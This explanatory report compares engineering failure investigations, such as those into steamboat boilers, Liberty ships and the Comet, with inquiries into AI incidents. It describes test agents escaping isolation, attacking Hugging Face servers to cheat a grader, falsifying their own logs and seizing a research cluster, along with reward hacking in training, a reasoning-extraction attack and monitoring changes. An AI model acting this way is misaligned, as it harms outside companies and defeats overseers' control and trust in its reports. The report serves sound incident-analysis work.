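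Such warnings can be valuable because the same flaw often affects several companies. In summer 2026, independent researchers tested a way to steal the hidden reasoning a model produces while working on an answer. The companies encrypt this reasoning, but the researchers passed it to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that they tested the attack on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that it stopped working after the companies had acknowledged the report. Because outsiders found the flaw and told the companies about it, the case is evidence that a shared channel would be useful, but not that its members would have reported the flaw themselves.

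### Reports about copied models

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel protects the members' products as well as the public. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is common and often legitimate, but the companies object when a competitor does it against their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

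Competitors can detect some attacks more easily by pooling their reports. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes how Chinese developers spread their requests across many providers and routes so that no single company sees the whole pattern. In one July campaign, OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days. It later shared its findings with the Forum and government channels, and warned that other companies' systems might have related weaknesses.

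The companies present this as safety work, with some justification. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that a copy can acquire a model's skill at cyberattacks without the safeguards that restrict its use. If the copier also releases the copy's weights, anyone can run it and no developer can block a dangerous request. But the companies also stand to lose a lot of money. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reports that they fear imitations could undercut them on price, and that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year.

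Both motives are probably real. That makes copying a poor test of whether rivals will share bad news, because the culprit is an outsider, every member gains from catching it, and the company that reports it has little to be ashamed of. A company would find it much harder to admit that its own monitoring had missed a dangerous agent for a month. OpenAI's account does include some bad news about itself. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards 54% of the time on average. OpenAI published that figure alongside the 0.2% result for its newer model.

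Meserole told Congress that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, had made the members careful about even discussing how to identify copying by distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). An article in Just Security argues that antitrust fears are a central reason why AI developers don't collaborate more on security, although competition and personal rivalries may also limit them. The article's writers helped develop the proposal behind a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect good-faith collaboration on listed AI security risks. Google supports the bill. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would bear the burden of proof and remain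 liable for coordination on anything else. Even with this legal protection, companies would still have a reason to withhold information that could damage their reputations.

### What counts as an incident

Airlines started with an advantage in sharing safety data that AI developers lack. Flight recorders measure altitude, speed and other standard quantities whether or not anything goes wrong. Two airlines can use the same rule to flag every landing in which the aircraft was still well above its target speed at 1,000 feet. Each knows how many flights it made, so they can compare rates. Many airlines also fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so they often face the same hazards. Nuclear operators, who circulate accounts of mishaps to other plants, are in a similar position.

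AI companies have no agreed definition of an incident. The case in which an OpenAI model hacked into another company's servers during testing clearly counts, but most cases are less clear. If an agent deletes a customer's files while tidying a folder, one developer may record a safety incident, another a software bug and a third a careless instruction from the customer. If the first reports 50 such cases and the third reports none, nobody can tell whose agents are safer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague definitions lead to inconsistent reports and that very broad ones make serious cases hard to spot, but it has not settled on a definition. It says the right scope depends on the regulations, the type of risk and what the system can do.

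AI companies keep logs of their agents' actions, and these can be far more detailed than a pilot's memory of a bad landing. But the logs may contain customers' private conversations and business secrets, and no simple threshold separates a normal run from a dangerous one. Companies could begin by pooling reports of a few events that they can all recognise. For instance, they might count how many times agents used a password without permission per hour of work. Developers could add less obvious failures as they learned to recognise them.

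Anonymity is also harder to preserve with six members than with more than 40. If a report describes an unusual product feature or a distinctive way of training a model, the other five may guess where it came from. A neutral analyst like MITRE could remove some of those details, but in AI an investigator may need them to find the cause. Adding members would help hide the source, but each new member is another competitor that might misuse the report.

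### Secrecy and the public

A private channel can alert six companies to a danger without informing their customers. At the June hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was asked about an AI system that wrongly shut down part of a city's water network. He said the public would probably have to rely on the city to disclose what had happened, because the companies would not be forthcoming. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that intellectual property concerns must not excuse withholding information that could help governments and the public understand and reduce risks.

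The Forum has good reason to keep some of this information private. Publishing a working jailbreak before companies have a fix would help attackers, and members would report less if every rough early finding became public. For tests of biological risk, the Forum has proposed three levels of disclosure, with some results going to everyone, some only to trusted experts, and some to nobody outside the company. It also separates voluntary sharing, which suits near misses, from formal reports to the authorities about serious incidents. It does not want voluntary sharing to trigger formal reports, because companies would then share less.

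Aviation also keeps a great deal secret, but it discloses more to the public and involves government. Government investigators publish their findings on major accidents, CAST publishes its agreed remedies, and the FAA takes part in both CAST and ASIAS. The Forum's agreement covers only the companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share suitable information with governments. It could publish how many reports its members had made, how many had led to a fix, and how long the fixes took, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

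## How engineers found the causes of failures nobody understood

Once companies have shared their reports, somebody still has to find out why a failure happens, even when it is new to everyone. Engineers have done this for boilers on American steamboats, welded cargo ships in the Second World War and the first jet airliner, all of which failed in ways that puzzled their makers. The investigations took about seven years for the boilers, three years for the ships and five months for the airliner. Because these are famous successes, they show how an investigation can work but are weaker evidence of how often investigations succeed.

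### Steamboat boilers

Water in a high-pressure boiler is far hotter than its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If the metal gives way, much of the water turns to steam at once and the boiler explodes. The first explosion to kill people on an American steamboat happened in 1816. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 boats that blew up on western rivers over the next three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country.

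Engineers had many theories about why boilers exploded. Some thought that red-hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. One respected engineer thought an overheated boiler stored so much heat that any water pumped into it would instantly become steam. Many steamboat men in the West believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. Each theory implied a different precaution, so a law based on the wrong one might not have saved anyone.

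In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, appointed a committee of 17 to investigate steam boiler explosions. The committee included scientists, the head of the city's steam-powered waterworks and Matthias Baldwin, a machine builder who later made locomotives. Its members doubted that they could raise enough money for experiments, so they planned to send out questionnaires and look for patterns in the answers. The institute's *Explosions of Steam Boilers* lists letters sent that year from places as far apart as Geneva, New York, and New Albany, Indiana.

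Congress had meanwhile asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find a way to prevent the accidents. He hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them and said the matter was none of the government's business. Late that summer Ingham read about the Franklin Institute's work in a newspaper and offered to pay for some of it. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist on the committee, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham told him to go ahead. According to Invention & Technology, this was the first time the US government had paid for private research.

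Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a 14-inch glass cylinder with brass ends, which let them watch the water inside, and the other was a three-foot iron cylinder in a brick furnace. They tested the theories one at a time. When they pumped water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. They found no explosive hydrogen in the gas they drew off. In an abandoned quarry outside the city, they let the pressure in a boiler build slowly until it burst, and the explosion was as deadly as one caused by a sudden rise in pressure.

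They also tested the safety devices. French law required steamboat boilers to have plugs of a soft alloy that would melt at a set temperature and give warning. The group found that steam pressure could squeeze part of the alloy out before the plug opened, and what remained melted at a different temperature. Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube, where the heat could reach it but the pressure couldn't. The taps that crews used to check the water level were misleading too, and a glass tube worked better if the crew kept it clean. A separate group under Walter Johnson, a chemist and geologist, built a machine to measure how much strength iron and copper lose when they get hot.

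The committee found that the explosions had several causes. A boiler could burst without any mysterious force if the pressure rose gradually or heat weakened the metal, and the committee agreed with the common view that careless and untrained engineers were often to blame. It issued its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837, and recommended regular inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for owners who ignored them.

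Congress did nothing until April 1838, when the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. More than 300 people were aboard, and 117 survived. The law that followed required inspections but gave inspectors almost no way to stop a boat that had failed one. Congress did not pass a law with real powers until 1852, about 15 years after the committee had finished, and American engineers had no common code for building boilers until 1915.

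The research may have done some good before then. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compiled figures on explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers and found that boilers had been getting steadily safer for each mile a passenger travelled. The 1852 law cut explosions sharply at first, unlike the 1838 law. Langlois and his colleagues suggest that the government may have helped more by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating. But builders were also learning from experience, which would produce a steady improvement too, so it is hard to be sure.

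Bache correctly explained why the old plugs failed, but his protected alloy, one of the committee's ideas, did badly in practice. It led to a device called the safety guard, which the inventor Cadwallader Evans perfected in 1850. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury had the guard installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, although it apparently did not work well. The engineers on board called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and resented losing control of their machinery. By the early 1860s they had got rid of them.

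### Welded ships

The shipyards that built America's wartime cargo fleet welded steel plates together because it was much faster than riveting them. In January 1943, the *Schenectady*, a new tanker that had just finished its sea trials, was docked in Portland, Oregon. On a cold night, in calm water, its deck and sides cracked open and it broke almost in two. The load on its deck was well within what the steel should have been able to bear.

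Other ships cracked at sea. By April 1946, 1,442 incidents had been reported on 972 of the roughly 5,000 ships built for the US Maritime Commission, according to figures from Peter Elphick's book *Liberty* cited in *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008). Most of these cracks were minor, but about two dozen ran right across the main deck. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died because of the fractures.

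The welding seemed the obvious cause, since riveted ships had rarely broken up like this. Hurried welders leave flaws, and a weld shrinks as it cools, which locks stress into the plates on either side. Others blamed the steel, especially after a Senate committee heard in 1943 that one mill had been falsifying its tests.

That April the Secretary of the Navy ordered a formal inquiry. The US Navy Department's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947) names the chairman as Harvey F. Johnson, the Coast Guard's chief engineer. The other members came from the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that sets rules for building ships and checks that builders follow them. The government paid university and public laboratories to do the experiments. It also owned most of the ships, so it could tell crews to report every crack and have shipyards cut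 out the broken plates.

Steel normally stretches before it breaks. A crack in warm steel has to tear and deform the metal ahead of it, which uses energy, so the crack often stops. In cold steel, the metal at the crack's tip can instead split along flat planes inside its crystals with hardly any stretching, which is called brittle fracture. This takes so little energy that the tension already in a ship's deck can drive the crack from one side to the other in a fraction of a second.

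Each steel has a transition temperature, below which it behaves in this brittle way. The change happens over a range of temperatures, which shifts with the thickness of the plate, the speed of loading and the sharpness of any notch. A notch is a sharp corner, cut or flaw where stress builds up and the surrounding metal prevents the steel from stretching. The Liberty ship, the standard wartime cargo vessel, had several large notches in its design. Many of the worst cracks started at the square corners of the cargo hatches in its deck. Others started at a cut-out for a ladder at the edge of the deck, or at a bad weld.

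The mills' usual test could not detect the problem. An inspector slowly pulled a smooth bar of steel at room temperature until it broke. A plate could pass this test easily and still be brittle at a notch in winter.

The investigators used an impact test instead. A technician cuts a small notch in a steel bar, cools the bar to a chosen temperature and places it in the path of a heavy pendulum. The pendulum breaks the bar and swings up the other side. The less it rises, the more energy the steel has absorbed. By repeating the test at different temperatures, the technician can find where the steel changes from tough to brittle.

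Metallurgists at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) examined plates from ships that had broken. *Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) reported the first results. The laboratory sorted the plates by whether a crack had started in, run through or stopped in them. At the temperature of the accident, plates in which a crack had started generally absorbed less than about 10 foot-pounds (14 joules) of energy, while those that had stopped one usually absorbed more. Engineers later took 15 foot-pounds as a rough dividing line between acceptable and dangerous ship steel. The comparison is convincing because plates from the same hull had been through the same accident at the same temperature, and the steel still made a difference.

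The board concluded in 1946 that the fractures came from notches in steel that was too sensitive to them at the temperatures where the ships sailed. It did not think stress locked in by welding had contributed much. Welding still mattered because it makes a hull effectively one piece of steel, so a crack can keep going, whereas in a riveted hull a crack usually stops at the edge of a plate.

The yards began modifying ships during the war, before the cracks were fully explained. They rounded off and reinforced hatch corners, and fitted riveted strips along the hull to stop cracks from spreading. The modified ships cracked much less often, even though their steel was no better. The American Bureau of Shipping did not tighten its rules for the steel in thick hull plates until the late 1940s.

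After the board dissolved, the Ship Structure Committee continued the research. Its members in 1949 were the Army, the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping. When an Argentine ship, the *Capitan*, broke in a similar way, Argentina let the committee examine it. The committee wrote that neither this case nor later American ones gave any reason to amend the board's conclusions. These cases were a fairly strong test of the board's theory, because the board could not have fitted it to ships that had not yet broken. The committee was still publishing research in 1984, including *Updating of Fillet Weld Strength Parameters for Commercial Shipbuilding*.

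### The Comet

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its skin had to withstand a larger difference between the air pressure inside and outside. The difference was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual.

An aircraft cabin's skin stretches slightly each time the cabin is pressurised and relaxes when the pressure is released. After enough flights, the metal can crack from fatigue, and higher stress means it takes fewer cycles. The load would spread evenly through the skin of a plain tube, but it cannot pass through a window, so it concentrates around the edge, especially at the corners. Engineers call this a stress concentration. A bolt hole near the corner raises the stress there further.

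On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights the next day and set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board. The Board was a private body that did much of the government's work of certifying aircraft, and airlines, manufacturers and insurers held most of its seats. Of the three cases, this committee came closest to a joint industry investigation.

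The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how the committee looked for the cause of the crash near Elba. Its members had little wreckage to examine. They listed everything they could imagine going wrong, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, engine fires and fatigue in the wings. They did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because de Havilland had pressurised a test section 18,000 times before it cracked, and the aircraft that crashed had made only 1,290 pressurised flights. They decided that fire was the most likely cause and made many modifications. The government's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation, but saw no reason to keep the Comets grounded.

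Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

Ministers now gave the whole problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre at Farnborough. Engineers Ireland's *Beyond the limits of imagination* reports that Winston Churchill, then prime minister, told the RAE's director, Arnold Hall, to spare nothing. Hall's staff noticed that both aircraft had failed near the top of their climb, when the pressure on the cabin was close to its highest, and that the recent modifications seemed to rule out many other causes. On 18 April Hall decided to test an entire cabin for fatigue.

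The RAE put a used Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank with its wings sticking out, and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. To imitate a flight, the staff pumped more water into the cabin until it reached normal flight pressure, pushed the wings up and down as gusts would, and then released the pressure. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a cabin that failed would only split, and they could repair it and continue the test. A cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

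The test began in early June. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after the equivalent of another 1,830 the cabin split open at the corner of a window. Algae from the water had stained part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been there for several cycles before it suddenly spread.

| Aircraft or test piece | Pressurisations before it failed |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 |
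| G-ALYU, in service and then in the tank | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 900 |

The tank test proved that a Comet's cabin could fail early from fatigue, but the RAE needed the wreckage to find out whether this had happened at Elba. The Royal Navy had been searching the seabed with underwater television cameras, and by the end of August it had raised about 70% of the aircraft. The RAE pieced the cabin back together. Marks on the wings showed that parts of the cabin had struck them while the wings were still attached, so the cabin had burst first and the fire had come later.

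The piece where the break began was still missing. The RAE's staff reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some parts clear, and asked for a search further back along the flight path. The water there was so deep that it could only be searched by trawling. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a section of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials. The section showed signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a window corner.

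### Why the maker's tests had misled everyone

The rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice the working pressure because it believed, as did the Air Registration Board, that a cabin strong enough for that would not suffer from fatigue in normal use. When other engineers began to doubt this, the company pressurised the same test section thousands more times. It cracked at the corner of a window, but only after many more cycles than the 10,000 flights the company expected a Comet to make.

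The earlier test, at double the normal working pressure, had made the test section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. It permanently stretched the skin at the window corners, and when the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. Normal working pressure then put less tension on the corners, where cracks would otherwise have started. The official inquiry called this added resistance at least a partial explanation for the section's long life, and the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the long life largely to it. The section also ended in a stiff wall close to the windows, which may have altered the stress around them.

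The company had also calculated the wrong stress for this purpose. Its figure of 28,000 pounds per square inch was an average over two or three inches of skin near the corner, but a fatigue crack can start from a single overstressed point. After the tank test, the RAE glued strain gauges to the cabin and estimated about 43,000 at the very edge. A single steady pull would break the metal at about 65,000.

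Even a perfect copy of the cabin would have been only one specimen. The inquiry heard that when engineers test supposedly identical structures at high stress, the longest-lived can last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. If de Havilland's section was the best of its kind, it could have lasted to 18,000 while another cabin failed at 2,000.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, at first doubted the RAE's explanation that fatigue was the cause. He thought it unlikely that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if the one in the tank had lasted 3,000. The RAE answered that the three results differed by a factor of just over three, well within the usual spread. Tye could not name a cause the RAE had overlooked, and he agreed that fatigue would be the most probable cause if investigators had eliminated all the others. The judge, Lord Cohen,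 used that reasoning to reach his conclusion about Elba. The case was weaker for Naples because the aircraft lay in very deep water and the RAE had almost no wreckage from it.

Cohen held the inquiry in public in October and November 1954. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported to American readers that British scientists had explained the failure "without excuse or coverup". The published 1955 report included the stresses, the cycle counts, photographs of the cracks and an account of why the maker's test had gone wrong, so any competitor could read it. A 1956 change to the British rules required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin that had not been through earlier strength tests.

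The FAA describes the Comet as the aircraft from which the whole industry learned how pressurised cabins fatigue. It is less clear how much each competitor took from the report. Boeing designed its 707 so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load and stop the crack from spreading, but the prototype first flew in July 1954, before Cohen's hearings began. De Havilland used thicker skin and redesigned the windows, and a new version of the Comet entered airline service in 1958.

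### Conditions for a successful investigation

The three investigations had five things in common, though not to the same degree.

1. **Physical evidence.** The investigators worked on the failed object or on something that would fail in the same way. BOAC's committee had neither in early 1954, and its list of possible causes was no substitute.
2. **A way to get that evidence without the owner's goodwill.** The US government owned the cargo ships, and the British government could ground the Comet and send the Navy to look for it. The Franklin Institute had no such power, and managed only because a boiler is simple and cheap enough to copy.
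3. **Money from someone other than the maker.** Governments paid for most of the work. The investigators were not always outsiders, since the ship inquiry included the body that had ordered the ships and the one that had approved their designs.
4. **Tests that other people could repeat.** The pressure in Bache's boiler could have risen when he added water, and the Comet in the tank could have lasted 20,000 flights. Either result would have counted against the investigators' eventual conclusions.
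5. **Publication.** Outsiders could check the reasoning, and competitors could change their own designs.

The RAE knew almost nothing about how the Comet had been designed, and its investigation would probably have taken much longer without help from the aircraft's designers. De Havilland repaired G-ALYU after the first failure so that the RAE could continue testing, helped to get the tank ready in a few weeks, and gave the court its own calculations even where they made the company look bad. Its engine company ran a jet engine on a swinging frame and showed that the odd cracks in the recovered engines came from the aircraft tumbling after it broke up.

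None of the three inquiries, however, was run by a consortium of makers alone. The Comet is the only case in which a group close to that tried first, and it failed. Nobody was hiding anything, and Cohen did not blame de Havilland. The committee shared the company's confidence in its test, as did the officials who let the aircraft fly again. An independent investigator might well have made the same mistake in January, since the RAE began to suspect the cabin only after the second crash. But the RAE had no aircraft to sell or timetable to restore, and it had the authority to start again.

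Companies can sometimes do this work themselves, as the chemical firms in DIERS did with emergency vents. Firms must also have solved many failures privately, but their competitors could not learn from any results they didn't publish.

An explanation also does little good if nobody has to act on it. The Comet could not carry passengers again until de Havilland had dealt with the windows, so the company had a strong reason to act quickly. Steamboat owners were free to keep running the same boilers after the Franklin Institute reported, and many did.

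## Who investigates failures of frontier AI systems

Frontier AI has no investigator who can examine a failed system without the developer's permission, as British investigators could when they tested a Comet aircraft in a water tank to explain the Comet crashes. When a model does something its developer never intended, the developer holds the model, the logs and the training data, and decides who else may see them. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. OpenAI published one inquiry, and three outside researchers it had invited published another. Neither was the work of a joint body, but they are a good test of whether anybody can yet find the cause of an AI failure.

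### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

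On 8 July some of the agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal server, and some got onto the internet. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

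Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents misusing the same server, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not realise how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

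### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details within days, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and the company promised a technical report. It also agreed to let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR.

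METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period (26 June to 13 July) and agreed on seven questions with the researchers, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says it flagged every removal that mattered to the report's conclusions.

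The agreement left out most questions about causes. The researchers could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI added about 200 more. They later checked how much was missing by picking random messages from the board and searching for the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the researchers back twice, and in mid-August gave them nearly all the rest, about 1,300 in total. They could then trace 93 of 100 random messages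 to the exact action that produced them.

The extra data changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. Cotra told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that the team's view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days. A report after the first visit would have been much less accurate, and OpenAI did not have to offer a second visit.

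### What the agents were trying to do

METR's researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that are impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task, but the research paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the grader worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flag.

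Early accounts said that the agents wanted to steal solutions, and OpenAI's report still puts most weight on that motive. The evidence does not clearly distinguish it from an interest in the grader. METR had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that is looking for the grader.

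The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The researchers searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing to test an idea for the others.

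At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked entries, in which the recorded command or result differed from the real one. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. When agents wrote about tampering, they were nearly always trying to fool the automated grader and only rarely a person. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, shortly before they might have submitted their answers.

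### Why they behaved like this

OpenAI published its own 38-page report on 26 August, the same day as METR. It covers the whole period from May to July and addresses how training produced this behaviour, which METR could not address.

OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of records from training and testing. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had become more likely to probe systems that were off limits, and training had sometimes rewarded this. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and got a good score, which reinforced the behaviour. Serious cases of agents passing each other data without permission also increased during the run. OpenAI thinks this began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

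OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds two more causes: the agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, and they adopted goals from one another. The evidence for persistence is fairly strong. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had let them reason for longer.

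This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the part about training is mostly that probing increased during training and the model later probed a great deal in the test. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". Testing this would require training a similar model without those rewards and seeing whether it behaved the same way, which OpenAI does not report having done. It did find that the model instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test. That is good evidence that these safeguards work, but it does not show where the tendency came from.

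OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors during the review to recognise this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident in hindsight is a fairly easy test.

The company has made changes without waiting for proof of the cause. It now monitors models' written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

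Outsiders have checked little of OpenAI's report. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but METR did not see the report before publication, and verifying it was outside METR's remit. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the report contains almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although OpenAI's shorter summary includes some.

### Who set the terms

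Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. For example, the period METR could examine ended just before agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, between 13 and 19 July, and gained full control of one of its research clusters. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that this takeover was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging the incident's severity.

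Dependence on the company also affected the writing. In a footnote, METR's researchers say they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs another invitation will feel the same pressure.

In OpenAI's defence, no law required it to invite outside investigators, and it supplied more than it had first agreed to. In early August, METR offered to finish with the incomplete transcripts as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, but collected the missing data anyway. The researchers describe its staff as forthcoming. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use the experience to better support future independent investigations.

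Some secrecy is legitimate, since transcripts can reveal how a company builds its models. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that makers of aircraft and nuclear systems also have intellectual property to protect, and that experts still get access to those systems.

### What METR wants investigators to have

METR proposed such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to systematically record incidents in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

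The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone and how their reasoning developed. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. The inquiry at OpenAI did much less than this.

| METR's proposal | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
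| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts | Just over 90% of activity on the main board, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for earlier cases | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove some training data, retrain, and compare | Outside the agreed scope |
| Take weeks or months if necessary | Six days on site |

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their task, deceived the people in charge of them, or both. In one, an agent designed an attack that would erase itself after running. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, adds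 that 16% of successful runs on the hardest test tasks involved cheating.

The main conclusion, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge. METR carried out a second round of risk assessments between August and October.

A count of 44 cannot show how common such incidents are without the number of tasks agents performed, and the companies took part voluntarily. But an investigator with access to four developers can notice things that an inquiry into one would miss. For example, METR's Hugging Face report mentions that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. If so, the failure may not be specific to OpenAI's training, and it would be worth finding out what the developers' methods have in common.

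### Better records and unreliable analysts

An AI incident can leave far more evidence than an air crash. Investigators of the Comet crashes had to work out from scratches on a wing which part had broken first, whereas an agent's transcript lists its actions in order, often with written reasons. The public rarely sees such material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* found in 2025 that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data and so leaves out the agent's reasoning. Investigators can also run identical copies of a model as many times as they like, changing one condition each time, whereas individual Comets differed slightly.

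Transcripts and reruns are both less useful to investigators than they seem. Unlike aircraft wreckage, transcripts can be altered by the system under investigation, and some of OpenAI's agents did alter theirs. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out what led to an action. Reruns depend on access to the model, and OpenAI locked the research model away after the incident, telling METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing the explanation on the model that had done most of the damage.

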